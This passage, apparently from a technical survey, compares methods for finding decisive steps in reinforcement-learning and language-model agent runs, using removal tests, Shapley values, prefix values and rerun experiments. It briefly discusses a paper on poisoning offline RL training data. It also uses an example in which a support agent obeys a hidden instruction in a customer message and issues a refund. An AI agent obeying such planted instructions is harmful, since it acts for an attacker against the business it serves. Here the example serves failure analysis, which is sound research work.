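The differences shrink as the budget grows. At 30% of steps in StarCraft II, all four methods cause the same loss, so the test can no longer rank them. Choosing steps by state value causes almost no loss in Pong at 10%, probably because V is highest when the agent has nearly won the point and its next move hardly matters.

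This comparison has no random picks, so it is hard to tell which of the losses are larger than random picks would cause. Another experiment on Pong suggests that some are not. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, trained one network to predict the return from a video of an episode and another to find the few frames sufficient for that prediction. They then disturbed a Pong agent at 30 steps in episodes of 200. Disturbing random steps lowered its winning rate by about 55 points, and disturbing the steps their method picked lowered it by 78.

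Four older methods had lowered it by only 20 to 30 points, and EDGE had lowered it by 65. Liu and colleagues took those figures from the EDGE paper instead of rerunning the methods, so differences between the agents may explain part of the gap. Still, comparing the four older methods only with each other would have identified the best of them without showing that random selection might do better.

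Comparison with random picks also revealed a failure in the new method. Liu and colleagues trained their network on episodes from one agent and used it on an agent trained from a different random seed. The network's picks lowered the winning rate by 31 points, while random picks lowered it by 63. Training on episodes from several agents increased the drop to 85 points. The single-agent version had apparently learned which moments mattered to one policy, which made its picks for another policy worse than random ones.

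### A random control in training

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplified the mask's training and added random selection as a baseline. The original and simplified masks both scored higher on fidelity than random selection in all eight tasks, which ranged from simulated robots to network defence. The larger experiment tested whether critical states help to improve an agent whose training has stalled. RICE starts some training episodes from the state that the mask ranks highest in a recorded episode and the rest from the usual starting states, and it gives the agent a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. The control replaced the top-ranked state with a randomly chosen one from the recorded episode.

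| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | RICE with random states | RICE with its own mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Autonomous driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |

In Hopper and HalfCheetah, which simulate running robots, random states gave 86% and 94% of the improvement that the mask gave. Ordinary further training, without restarts from intermediate states, did about as well. These robots repeat similar strides, so almost any state from a run may be a reasonable place to restart training.

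How the states were chosen mattered much more in the other two tasks. In driving, random states gave only a fifth of the mask's improvement. In network defence, they left the agent worse than before, and the results had a standard deviation of 2.3, compared with 0.3 for the mask. If only the robot tasks had been tested, identifying critical states would have seemed hardly worth the effort. Without random states as a control, readers could have credited the mask with most of the gain in Hopper.

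### When the test and the score share a rule

The removal test in both papers replaces the agent's actions with random ones, which is also how the mask learns. Cheng and colleagues argue that the mask of RICE approximates

Q(s,a) − average of Q(s,a′) over all actions a′

This is the expected loss when a uniformly random action replaces the agent's own for one step, which is true criticality with n = 1. A high fidelity score is therefore good evidence that the mask has learned this quantity, but weaker evidence that the quantity measures importance better than one based on a different comparison.

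The skilled key-and-door agent, which always takes the key and opens the door, shows the bias clearly. Both actions have an advantage of 0, so ranking by advantage cannot distinguish them from the corridor move and does no better than random selection in this test. The mask would rank both actions above the corridor move, because a random choice at either point often leads to failure. But if the test drew its replacements from the agent's own policy, no selection would lower the return, so all the scores would be equal.

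An analyst can reduce this bias by repeating the test with a replacement rule that none of the scores used. If a score still outperforms random selection under several rules, the result is much less likely to come from a match between the score and the test.

### Five selectors on offline data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories and cannot try out actions itself. He, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared Shapley values, advantages and random selection on such data in *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation*, a paper on data poisoning, which means tampering with training data to make the resulting agent worse. They altered the actions each method selected, trained a policy on the altered data and measured its return. A lower return means that learning depended more on the selected actions.

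This test differs from removing an action from one recorded episode. An action that decided a single unusual episode may have little effect on a policy trained on many episodes, while an action that recurs throughout the data may have a large effect. The test doesn't replay episodes with missing actions, so its outcome doesn't depend on a rule for off-track states, though the scores still may.

The five selectors were random choice, ordinary Shapley values, advantages, advantages without access to rewards, and a new measure called the conditional Shapley value. The players in the new measure are state–action pairs, and the value of a coalition C is the expected return given that a trajectory contains the pairs in C:

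v_cond(C) = E[Σₜ rₜ | C]

The usual Shapley formula then averages each pair's marginal contribution to v_cond. He et al. use the conditional expectation to account for how later actions depend on earlier ones. When the data contain no rewards, they replace rₜ with a learned score F(sₜ,aₜ). A network learns F by distinguishing the state–action pairs in a small set of expert recordings from those in the data under study.

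Under a literal reading of the definition, each pair in the key-and-door example includes the state, so a coalition with the final pair describes an agent that has the key and opens the door. That coalition has a value of 1 whether or not it also includes the first pair, and no coalition has the agent try the door without a key.

| Pairs in the coalition | v_cond |
|---|---|
| none | 1/4 |
| key, corridor, or both | 1/2 |
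| any coalition with the door | 1 |

The scores are 1/12 for taking the key, 1/12 for the corridor move and 7/12 for opening the door, which add up to 3/4 as before. The corridor move ties with taking the key because seeing the agent in a state where it already has the key raises the expected return by the same amount. This is the usual drawback of conditioning on logged episodes. The advantages, which are 1/4, 0 and 1/2, correctly identify taking the key and opening the door as the useful actions.

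Requiring exact matches would also make all the scores equal on robot data, where positions and motor commands almost never recur. The expectation must therefore come from a model that generalises between similar pairs, but He and colleagues do not explain how they estimate the expectation. The hand calculation shows a potential problem with the definition, but their implementation may behave differently.

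The results cover three simulated robots that learn to run or hop. BCQ, CQL and IQL are offline learning algorithms that use different methods to limit how much the policy relies on actions missing from the data. DT is the Decision Transformer. Each number is the trained policy's return.

| Robot and algorithm | Unaltered | Random | Ordinary Shapley | Advantage | Advantage without rewards | Conditional Shapley |
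|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, BCQ | 86.7 ± 3.6 | 24.8 ± 5.4 | 34.4 ± 3.4 | 24.8 ± 3.4 | 35.2 ± 3.5 | 23.2 ± 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah, CQL | 92.8 ± 6.1 | 43.4 ± 6.7 | 38.4 ± 4.7 | 17.4 ± 4.7 | 21.7 ± 4.3 | 18.7 ± 4.7 |
| Hopper, CQL | 106.8 ± 3.1 | 31.5 ± 6.7 | 35.5 ± 4.7 | 26.5 ± 4.7 | 31.6 ± 3.7 | 23.4 ± 3.3 |
| Hopper, IQL | 97.4 ± 3.5 | 32.3 ± 8.5 | 33.3 ± 6.1 | 25.3 ± 3.5 | 38.5 ± 4.2 | 24.2 ± 4.1 |
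| Walker2d, IQL | 109.9 ± 2.8 | 62.4 ± 15.3 | 58.7 ± 10.5 | 27.1 ± 3.3 | 35.9 ± 5.3 | 25.7 ± 4.9 |
| Walker2d, DT | 107.7 ± 3.2 | 53.7 ± 5.4 | 55.3 ± 6.3 | 29.7 ± 4.4 | 36.8 ± 4.7 | 27.6 ± 4.1 |
| Average | 100.2 | 41.4 | 42.6 | 25.1 | 33.3 | 23.8 |

Random selection alone lowered the average return from 100.2 to 41.4. Selection by conditional Shapley value, the most damaging method, lowered it by a further 17.6 points. Random selection therefore caused 77% as much loss as the most damaging method, and without this control the benefit of selecting actions by Shapley value would have been greatly overestimated. Almost 60% of the extra loss came from the two Walker2d rows. With BCQ on HalfCheetah, the difference from random was only 1.6 points.

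Ordinary Shapley values were no better than random selection, causing more damage in two of the six rows and less in the other four. He et al. attribute this to the neglect of time order, since an ordinary coalition can keep an action after removing the steps that made it useful. Other explanations are possible, because they do not define the coalition value they used for this selector. If it was the sum of the recorded rewards at the kept steps, each action's score was its immediate reward. Selecting the steps with the largest rewards could easily do no better than chance for a robot that earns reward throughout its run.

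Estimation noise could have the same effect. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, far too many to compute exact Shapley values, and a ranking based on too few sampled coalitions is mostly random. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the conditional version also needs an approximation and did much better. The result is evidence against this implementation of ordinary Shapley values on this kind of data, but other choices of coalition value might still work.

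Conditional Shapley values and advantages with rewards were almost equally effective, at 23.8 and 25.1. Conditional Shapley values caused more damage in five of the six rows, but the largest difference was 3.1 points, and every difference was smaller than the reported spread of either method. If two methods were equally effective, one would still lead in at least five of six independent comparisons about a fifth of the time. The rows share robots and algorithms, so they provide less evidence than six independent comparisons would. Where the data include rewards, this experiment gives no good reason to prefer conditional Shapley values, which are more complicated.

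The conditional Shapley value's clear gain over advantages is on data without rewards. Advantages left an average return of 33.3 there, 9.5 points more than the conditional Shapley value. The gap exceeded the spread of both methods in every row except HalfCheetah with CQL. In three rows, advantages did no more damage than random selection. He and colleagues attribute this to the networks for Q and V, which amplify the errors in F. That is plausible because estimated advantages are sensitive to small errors.

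The comparison between the two reward-free methods is also the most even in the experiment, because both had to rely on F. The abstract does not include a conditional Shapley value computed from real rewards, so it is unclear how much better that measure would do with the same information as the ordinary advantage.

He et al. interpret the wide spread for random selection as a sign that its effects are unstable. The spread averages 8.0 points, about twice that of the conditional Shapley value, and 44% of the difference comes from Walker2d with IQL. Random selection will happen to pick critical actions in some trajectories and miss them in others, but this variation should largely cancel out over a big data set unless the selector altered only a few actions. Differences between training runs may contribute more to the spread. Separating the two effects would require repeated training on the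 same random selection.

The paper is a three-page extended abstract and omits details that would settle several of these questions. It does not report the share of actions altered, the number of runs or whether the figures after ± are standard deviations. The share matters most, because the gap between random selection and any score shrinks as more actions are altered. The paper also gives no timings, though He and colleagues name computational efficiency as a subject for future work. The text lists five learning algorithms, but the results cover only four of them and only six of the fifteen possible combinations with the three robots.

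F works without rewards, but it needs expert recordings. It measures how much an action resembles what an expert would do, so an unusual action that works well may get a low score. The method therefore suits collections such as driving logs, where rewards are missing but examples of competent driving are easy to obtain. Without expert examples, neither of the reward-free selectors can be used on such data, and random selection is the only one of the five that still works.

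## Finding the decisive steps of language-model agents

A simulated robot such as HalfCheetah takes 1,000 actions in an episode, each a small movement. A language-model agent often finishes within a hundred turns, and a single turn may contain a page of reasoning, a search query or a command that rewrites a file. There are fewer actions to test, but each test takes a lot of computation because a rerun calls the model again for every remaining turn. The model also samples its responses at random, so one rerun is weak evidence of what it would usually have done.

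### Returning to an earlier step

To test whether turn 20 of a software task was decisive, an experimenter has to restore the agent's files as well as its conversation. If the agent edited a file at turn 25 and the experimenter restores only the conversation, the rerun from turn 20 will start with that edit already in the file.

Without reruns, we may not even be able to tell from a log whether an action helped or did harm. Zhang proves this with an example, adapted here to tools. Suppose an agent picks one of two tools using information missing from the log, and always succeeds. The log is equally consistent with a world in which tool A would have worked every time and tool B only half of the time, and with the reverse.

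Software tasks are among the easier cases because the experimenter can copy the entire environment, but even these copies don't always behave the same way. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, re-executed the commands from 94 recorded runs and could reconstruct only 70 of them. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models can also respond differently to the same text, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice, because the arithmetic depends on how the provider batches requests.

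### Resampling one step

In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call causes the loss, but the agent made its mistake one step earlier, when it decided to refund the order.

Shah's software looks for such a step by keeping everything before step t, sampling a new action at t from the same model, and letting the agent continue. It repeats this many times and measures how much less often the run fails. The result is the observed outcome minus the expected outcome before step t, which is the advantage estimate with λ = 1. It has the same drawback for a single episode, since an irrelevant early step gets credit when the agent avoids a later mistake in the resampled runs.

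Shah's remedy is to identify the point of commitment, the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically detectable effect. This works well when one decision settles the outcome, but the step it selects can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose resampling a late step would rescue 2% of failed runs. Twenty reruns would probably include no rescue, but several thousand would detect the effect, and the method would then select this step over an earlier one that mattered far more. Subtracting each step's score from the score of the step before it avoids this problem because it gives prefix differences.

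One of Shah's artificial test cases has three steps, and the run fails only if the first two both go wrong. The reported total implies that each of these two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses again. In the recorded run both went wrong, so the failure probability to explain is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. The first three rows below are calculated by hand for this case.

| Increase in failure probability credited to each step | First error | Second error | Third step |
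|---|---|---|---|
| resample the step and everything after it | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0 |
| prefix difference | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Shapley value, exact | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0 |
| Shapley value, Shah's estimate | 0.44 | 0.45 | about 0 |

The resampling scores add up to 1.61, well over the total. The point of commitment is the second error, although the run would probably have succeeded if the agent had avoided either error.

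### Splitting the blame

In Shah's method, a coalition is a set of steps held at their recorded actions while the agent resamples the others, and its value is the probability of failure. If a failure requires two errors and both are rare, each error appears fully responsible when the other is held in place and almost irrelevant when the other step is resampled. The Shapley value averages these two comparisons, so each error gets half the blame.

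Shah's estimator pairs every random order of the steps with its reverse. If only two steps interact, each comes before the other in one of the two orders, so a single pair of orders splits the credit between them correctly, apart from noise in the rollouts.

The estimator doesn't use truncation, which saves rollouts by abandoning an order once the coalition's value is close to that of the full trajectory. Shah is concerned that truncation can skip a decisive late step. For example, a coalition that fails 80% of the time has a 0.41 probability of failing in all four of its rollouts. It then looks the same as the full trajectory, and a truncated estimator would stop before adding the step responsible for the remaining 20%.

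The steps in the artificial test are independent of one another, which real turns rarely are. Suppose the support agent decides to issue the refund 20% of the time when its choice is resampled, and always issues the refund once it has decided to. Prefix differences then assign the whole 0.8 increase in the probability of a refund to the decision and none to the call. But if holding the call fixed means forcing a refund whatever the agent has decided, either step alone guarantees the bad outcome, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4. Half of the blame then goes to the call, which Shah considers a mechanical consequence of the decision. Shapley values are therefore safer for steps that the agent could have taken independently than for a decision and the call that carries it out.

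### Where failed runs go wrong

Shen, Tang and colleagues avoid forced combinations by working only with prefix values, which they estimate by resuming a failed run many times within the remaining step limit. The share of the failure that belongs to step t is

shareₜ = [v(Pₜ₋₁) − v(Pₜ)] / v(P₀)

In a failed run, the chance of success starts at the agent's usual rate for the task and ends at zero, so the steps' shares of this drop add up to 1. If an agent normally succeeds 60% of the time, and one step lowers its chance to 50% and a later one lowers it to zero, their shares are 1/6 and 5/6. In a deterministic environment, each step's drop is the negative of its advantage.

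They ran an agent based on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. On most tasks the agent succeeded every time or never, and only 21 tasks had between two and six successes. These gave them 47 failed runs they could replay. They first resumed each run eight times from every fifth or tenth step, then looked more closely wherever the success rate had fallen sharply. Each run took about 331 continuations.

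In 17 of the runs, one drop accounted for at least half of the loss in the chance of success. In the other 30, the loss was spread over several steps. The largest drop came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong class, and successes fell from 9 in 32 continuations to none. Reads made up 81% of the decisive steps but also 75% of all steps, so a read was only slightly more likely than the average step to be decisive.

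The decisive steps tend to come early, but their exact positions are much less certain. When Shen, Tang and colleagues simulated repeating their measurements, the procedure identified the same decisive step in only 28% of repetitions and came within three steps of it in 47%. With 32 continuations on each side of a 0.3 drop, the success rates before and after it each have a standard error of about 0.08, so noise may make one of several smaller drops look like the largest. The point of no return was easier to establish. They defined it as the earliest step from which they could be 95% confident that the success rate was below 15%, and it typically came six steps after the largest drop.

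The researchers also asked four OpenAI models to read each run and mark its first mistake. The success rate did not fall at about two-thirds of the marked steps, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. The best models still did better than chance, as the steps around their choices contained 16% of the total loss on average, compared with 4% for a random step and 7% for the agent's first edit. When the researchers tested ten steps that a human annotator had labeled, the success rate did not fall at five of them.

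### Whether restarting helps

Knowing where a run went wrong is useful if the agent can abandon it in time and start the task again from the beginning, using the steps left in its limit. Shen, Tang and colleagues calculated that the overall success rate on the 21 tasks would rise from 0.44 to 0.57 if the agent restarted once a fresh attempt had a success rate at least 10 percentage points higher than continuing. Restarting at the step a model labelled as decisive would lower the overall rate by 0.03 to 0.08.

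Part of that contrast comes from the calculation's assumption that runs that would have succeeded are never restarted. In fact, the two newest models marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs and lost those successes. The researchers' test with real restarts is better evidence. They made eight fresh attempts for each of 30 failed runs, and 39% of the 240 attempts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. These restarts came after only seven steps on average, so most of the budget was still available.

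For a weaker agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, the calculated gain was only 0.05, because an agent that usually fails is likely to fail on a new attempt too. The results show how much a good estimate of the prefix value would help, but a working agent could not run 331 continuations to decide whether to start again. A practical controller needs an estimate that takes much less computation.

### Scoring the steps of a written skill

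Some agents follow a skill, a written set of instructions for a particular kind of task. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats blocks of these instructions as the players. It deletes every block outside the coalition, keeps the others in their original order, and measures how often the agent succeeds with the shortened text. The agent reads the shortened skill and chooses all its actions afresh, so the method avoids forcing an old action into a new conversation. The scores apply to instructions, not to the actions of one recorded run.

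Exact Shapley values were calculated for each block of three skills, which covered filling in offer letters, rescheduling factory jobs and turning dialogue into a graph. The skills had 10, 9 and 11 blocks, which required testing 1,024, 512 and 2,048 versions on three tasks each. One of the most valuable blocks, at 0.1155, was a rule for when the scheduling agent should move a job to another machine. A sentence in the offer-letter skill explaining why Word splits up placeholders scored −0.0194, because it was true but didn't help the agent decide what to do next.

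Liu, Zhang and colleagues then removed the highest-ranked blocks. Success fell faster with the Shapley ranking than with random removal, scores for each block on its own, or leave-one-out scores, which apply single-step replacement to the blocks. Many of the leave-one-out scores were also tied.

This comparison favours Shapley values because the removal curve shows the average success rate over all versions of the skill that lack the chosen blocks, not how well the complete skill works without them. Removing one block lowers this average by half of the block's mean contribution to all coalitions, and the Shapley value is a similar mean with different weights. An engineer who plans to delete one block from the finished skill may care more about the leave-one-out score.

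The measurements also differ in precision. With three test tasks, every success rate is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so ties are likely between leave-one-out scores, each of which is the difference between two such rates. For the ten-block skill, computing the Shapley values took 3,072 runs, while the leave-one-out scores needed 33. Using 3,072 runs for the leave-one-out scores would allow about 279 for each version of the skill and remove many of the ties.

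Liu, Zhang and colleagues observe that the steps' effects are mostly additive. If the effects were exactly additive, a block would contribute the same amount to every coalition, and its leave-one-out score would equal its Shapley value. Shapley values may therefore help here more by averaging many noisy measurements than by revealing joint causes.

The sampling method reduces computation by choosing each new version to differ by one block from several versions already tested. With 99 versions of a ten-block skill, this produced 206 usable comparisons, compared with 115 distinct ones from random orders. Its estimates were closer to the exact values than those of the other estimators for the same number of versions, but the budget of up to 300 versions was still a large fraction of the 1,024 possible ones.

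They warn against reading too much into scores in tightly coupled workflows. If one instruction tells the agent to create a file that every later instruction uses, deleting that instruction makes the whole procedure fail. Its large score then shows that the later instructions depend on it, but not that it is well written or difficult to follow.

### Choosing steps to train on

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* uses reruns to train software agents. At up to four steps of each training run, it restores the environment, samples a different action and lets the agent finish. It then replaces the usual advantage at that step with the outcome of the original run minus the outcome of the new one.

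This differs from the ordinary advantage because the alternative can never be the original action. If the other actions keep their relative probabilities, the expected difference is

A(s,a) / (1 − π(a|s))

If the agent takes an action 90% of the time, the difference between that action's expected outcome and the average for its alternatives is ten times the advantage. A good action that the agent usually takes therefore keeps a large score if the alternatives are bad, even though its advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more consistent. A single pair of runs, one with the action and one with an alternative, still gives a noisy estimate because later actions can also determine whether each run succeeds.

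The method chooses steps before it reruns them, so it needs an inexpensive sign of importance. It multiplies the agent's uncertainty about the action, measured as entropy, by a factor that depends on the tool:

score = entropy × (1 + 0.6 × type)

The type is coded as 0 for reading, 0.25 for a focused test, 0.75 for a shell command and 1 for an edit. In a separate check on 300 runs, the researchers measured outcome differences at steps chosen in four ways.

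| Selection | Picks in the top tenth by size of difference | Average size of difference |
|---|---|---|
| random | 10% | 0.11 |
| evenly spaced | 11% | 0.11 |
| entropy | 24% | 0.18 |
| entropy and tool type | 28% | 0.21 |

Entropy provides most of the gain over random selection, but 72% of the combined score's picks fall outside the top tenth. According to the paper, a large difference between sampled outcomes does not prove that the step caused the original result.

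The preference for edits seems to conflict with Shen, Tang and colleagues' finding that only 6% of decisive steps in failed runs were edits. The two studies used different agents, and the training study included successful runs. An uncertain edit may also be worth practising even if the agent had already misunderstood the problem. But the same preference may not help an analyst find the origin of a failure.

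Training with these differences raised the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified to 41.7%, compared with 36.7% for GRPO trained for the same time on the same hardware. For the same number of original runs, the reruns increased the computation from 188 to 321 GPU-hours. In a smaller experiment, the lead over GRPO fell from 2.8 percentage points to 1.4 when copying and replaying environments took twice the resources, and disappeared when it took four times the resources. Each of those figures comes from one training run. In the same experiment, four reruns gave 36.2% when they tested four different steps and 35.0% when they all tested one, which suggests that it is better to test many steps roughly than one step precisely.

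*ATLAS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead selects steps from successful expert runs. GPT-4o marks up to 30% of the steps in each run as critical, based on whether they contain plans, key observations, decisive actions or corrections of earlier mistakes. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, then receives the complete runs as input but is trained to reproduce only the marked steps. The table gives its average scores in ten training environments and four environments it was not trained on.

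| Steps used for training | Familiar environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| all steps | 60.5 | 36.2 |
| critical steps, 30% | 65.9 | 38.4 |
| random steps, 30% | 59.9 | 38.0 |
| steps not marked as critical, 30% | 56.2 | 29.9 |
| steps hardest for the model to predict, 30% | 53.2 | 22.1 |

Selecting critical steps clearly helped in familiar environments, except at a budget of 10%, where critical steps scored 59.0 and random ones 58.7. In new environments, critical steps beat the full runs by 2.2 points and random steps beat them by 1.9, so most of the improvement there may come from imitating the expert less often.

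The steps hardest to predict were the worst choice, although uncertainty worked well in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*. The two measures differ because entropy is high when several actions are plausible under the agent's policy, whereas a step is hard to predict when the expert takes an action to which the model assigns low probability. Such an action may reflect an important insight or just the expert's style.

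Chen, Li and colleagues also selected steps by the change in success rate, using five rollouts from each step. The resulting agents performed about as well as those trained on GPT-4o's choices. They scored 78.6 on the navigation task BabyAI, compared with 78.9 for the GPT-4o group, and both groups scored 60 on a weather-tool task. The comparison is rough because five rollouts often gave a success rate of 0 early in the run and 1 later. The researchers estimate that 2,000 runs of 25 steps would take at least 650,000 model calls. That figure corresponds to one rollout from each step, so five would take about 3.25 million calls.

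In a further check, starting the untrained model after the expert's critical steps raised its success rate from 54.8% to 76.4% on BabyAI and from 18% to 44% on a maze. But starting after any expert step may help by bringing the agent closer to the goal. Starting after randomly chosen expert steps would have shown how much of the improvement came from choosing critical steps.

### When joint causes justify the extra rollouts

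Two mistakes can combine in opposite ways. Shah's run fails only if both happen, whereas either is enough when an agent leaves the key behind and then leaves the door shut. If the correct action replaces a mistake and always works, the scores for the first and second mistakes are:

| | Correct one at a time | Chronological order | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| failure needs both mistakes | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
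| either mistake is enough | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

When the agent fails only if it makes both mistakes, testing one step at a time finds both, and the extra rollouts for Shapley values only turn the scores into fair shares. When either mistake alone is enough to cause failure, testing single steps finds neither, so the case for testing combinations is much stronger. But the Shapley values are the same in both cases, so an engineer can't use them to tell whether to correct one step or two.

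In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested methods for locating faulty messages on 90 artificial failures in teams of four agents. A third of the failures had one faulty message, a third needed two corrections together, and in the remaining third either of two corrections was enough. The experimenters supplied the correct version of each message, and each method had to find every smallest set of corrections that would restore success.

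| Method | Cases needing two corrections | All cases | Average replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| one message at a time | 0% | 66.7% | 10.7 |
| two highest exact Shapley values | 100% | 33.3% | 3,285 |
| all single messages and pairs | 100% | 100% | 56.3 |
| pairs selected using the dependency graph | 100% | 100% | 25.3 |
| random pair | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0 |

The graph-based search first tests single messages. It then sets aside any message that would have been enough alone and tests pairs of the others, provided the two messages come from different agents, neither depends on the other, and both feed into a later step. The search relies on an accurate record of these dependencies. When the researchers hid 10% of the links, its success rate fell from 100% to 55.2%.

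The Shapley result looks worse than it needs to, partly because the method always returns two messages. This guarantees a wrong answer when there is only one fault, although the harmless message would score zero and could be left out. The computation figure is also for calculating exact values, but if only two of ten messages interact, adding the corrections in one order and then in reverse would give the same values in about 20 replays. The individual contributions would also show how the mistakes combine, because the run succeeds again after the first correction if either is enough, and after the second if both are necessary. Averaging discards this information. When three corrections are necessary, one order and its reverse aren't enough, because the middle one of the three scores zero both times.

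It is uncertain how often real failures have joint causes. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) tried up to three corrections at each step of 1,299 failed runs and recomputed everything that followed. Correcting a single step repaired 42.7% of the runs, from 21.9% for difficult web questions to 52.4% for school mathematics. Most of these runs could be repaired at only one or two steps. On three of the four benchmarks, however, the researchers had a model predict whether each correction would work instead of running it.

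The remaining 57.3% do not necessarily have joint causes, because the proposed corrections may have been poor or the agent may have lacked the necessary information. The gradual failures in Shen, Tang and colleagues' study do not show that mistakes interact either, since several independent losses would produce the same curve. But a failure can have a joint cause even when a correction repairs it, because an agent that chooses its later steps again may avoid the second mistake without help.

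These results suggest testing single steps first, and combinations only if no single correction works. A 60-step run has 1,770 pairs of steps, and each pair may need several replays because the agent is random. If prefix values or a quick reading narrow the candidates to ten steps, only 45 pairs remain. A learned value model such as that of Bao and colleagues can also estimate interactions between pairs of steps without new rollouts, but these are interactions in the model's predictions and still need checking.

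Shapley values are worth the extra rollouts when someone needs a numerical share for each of several interacting steps, for instance to divide a training reward among agents that acted independently. They suit short workflows whose replays are reliable and take little compute, and where it still makes sense to hold one step fixed while changing another. For a single agent with 64 turns, sampling random orders requires about 25,000 rollouts in the worst case to keep the error on every score within even 0.2. Shen, Tang and colleagues used 331 rollouts per run, without that guarantee, and found that many failures began before the agent had edited a file.
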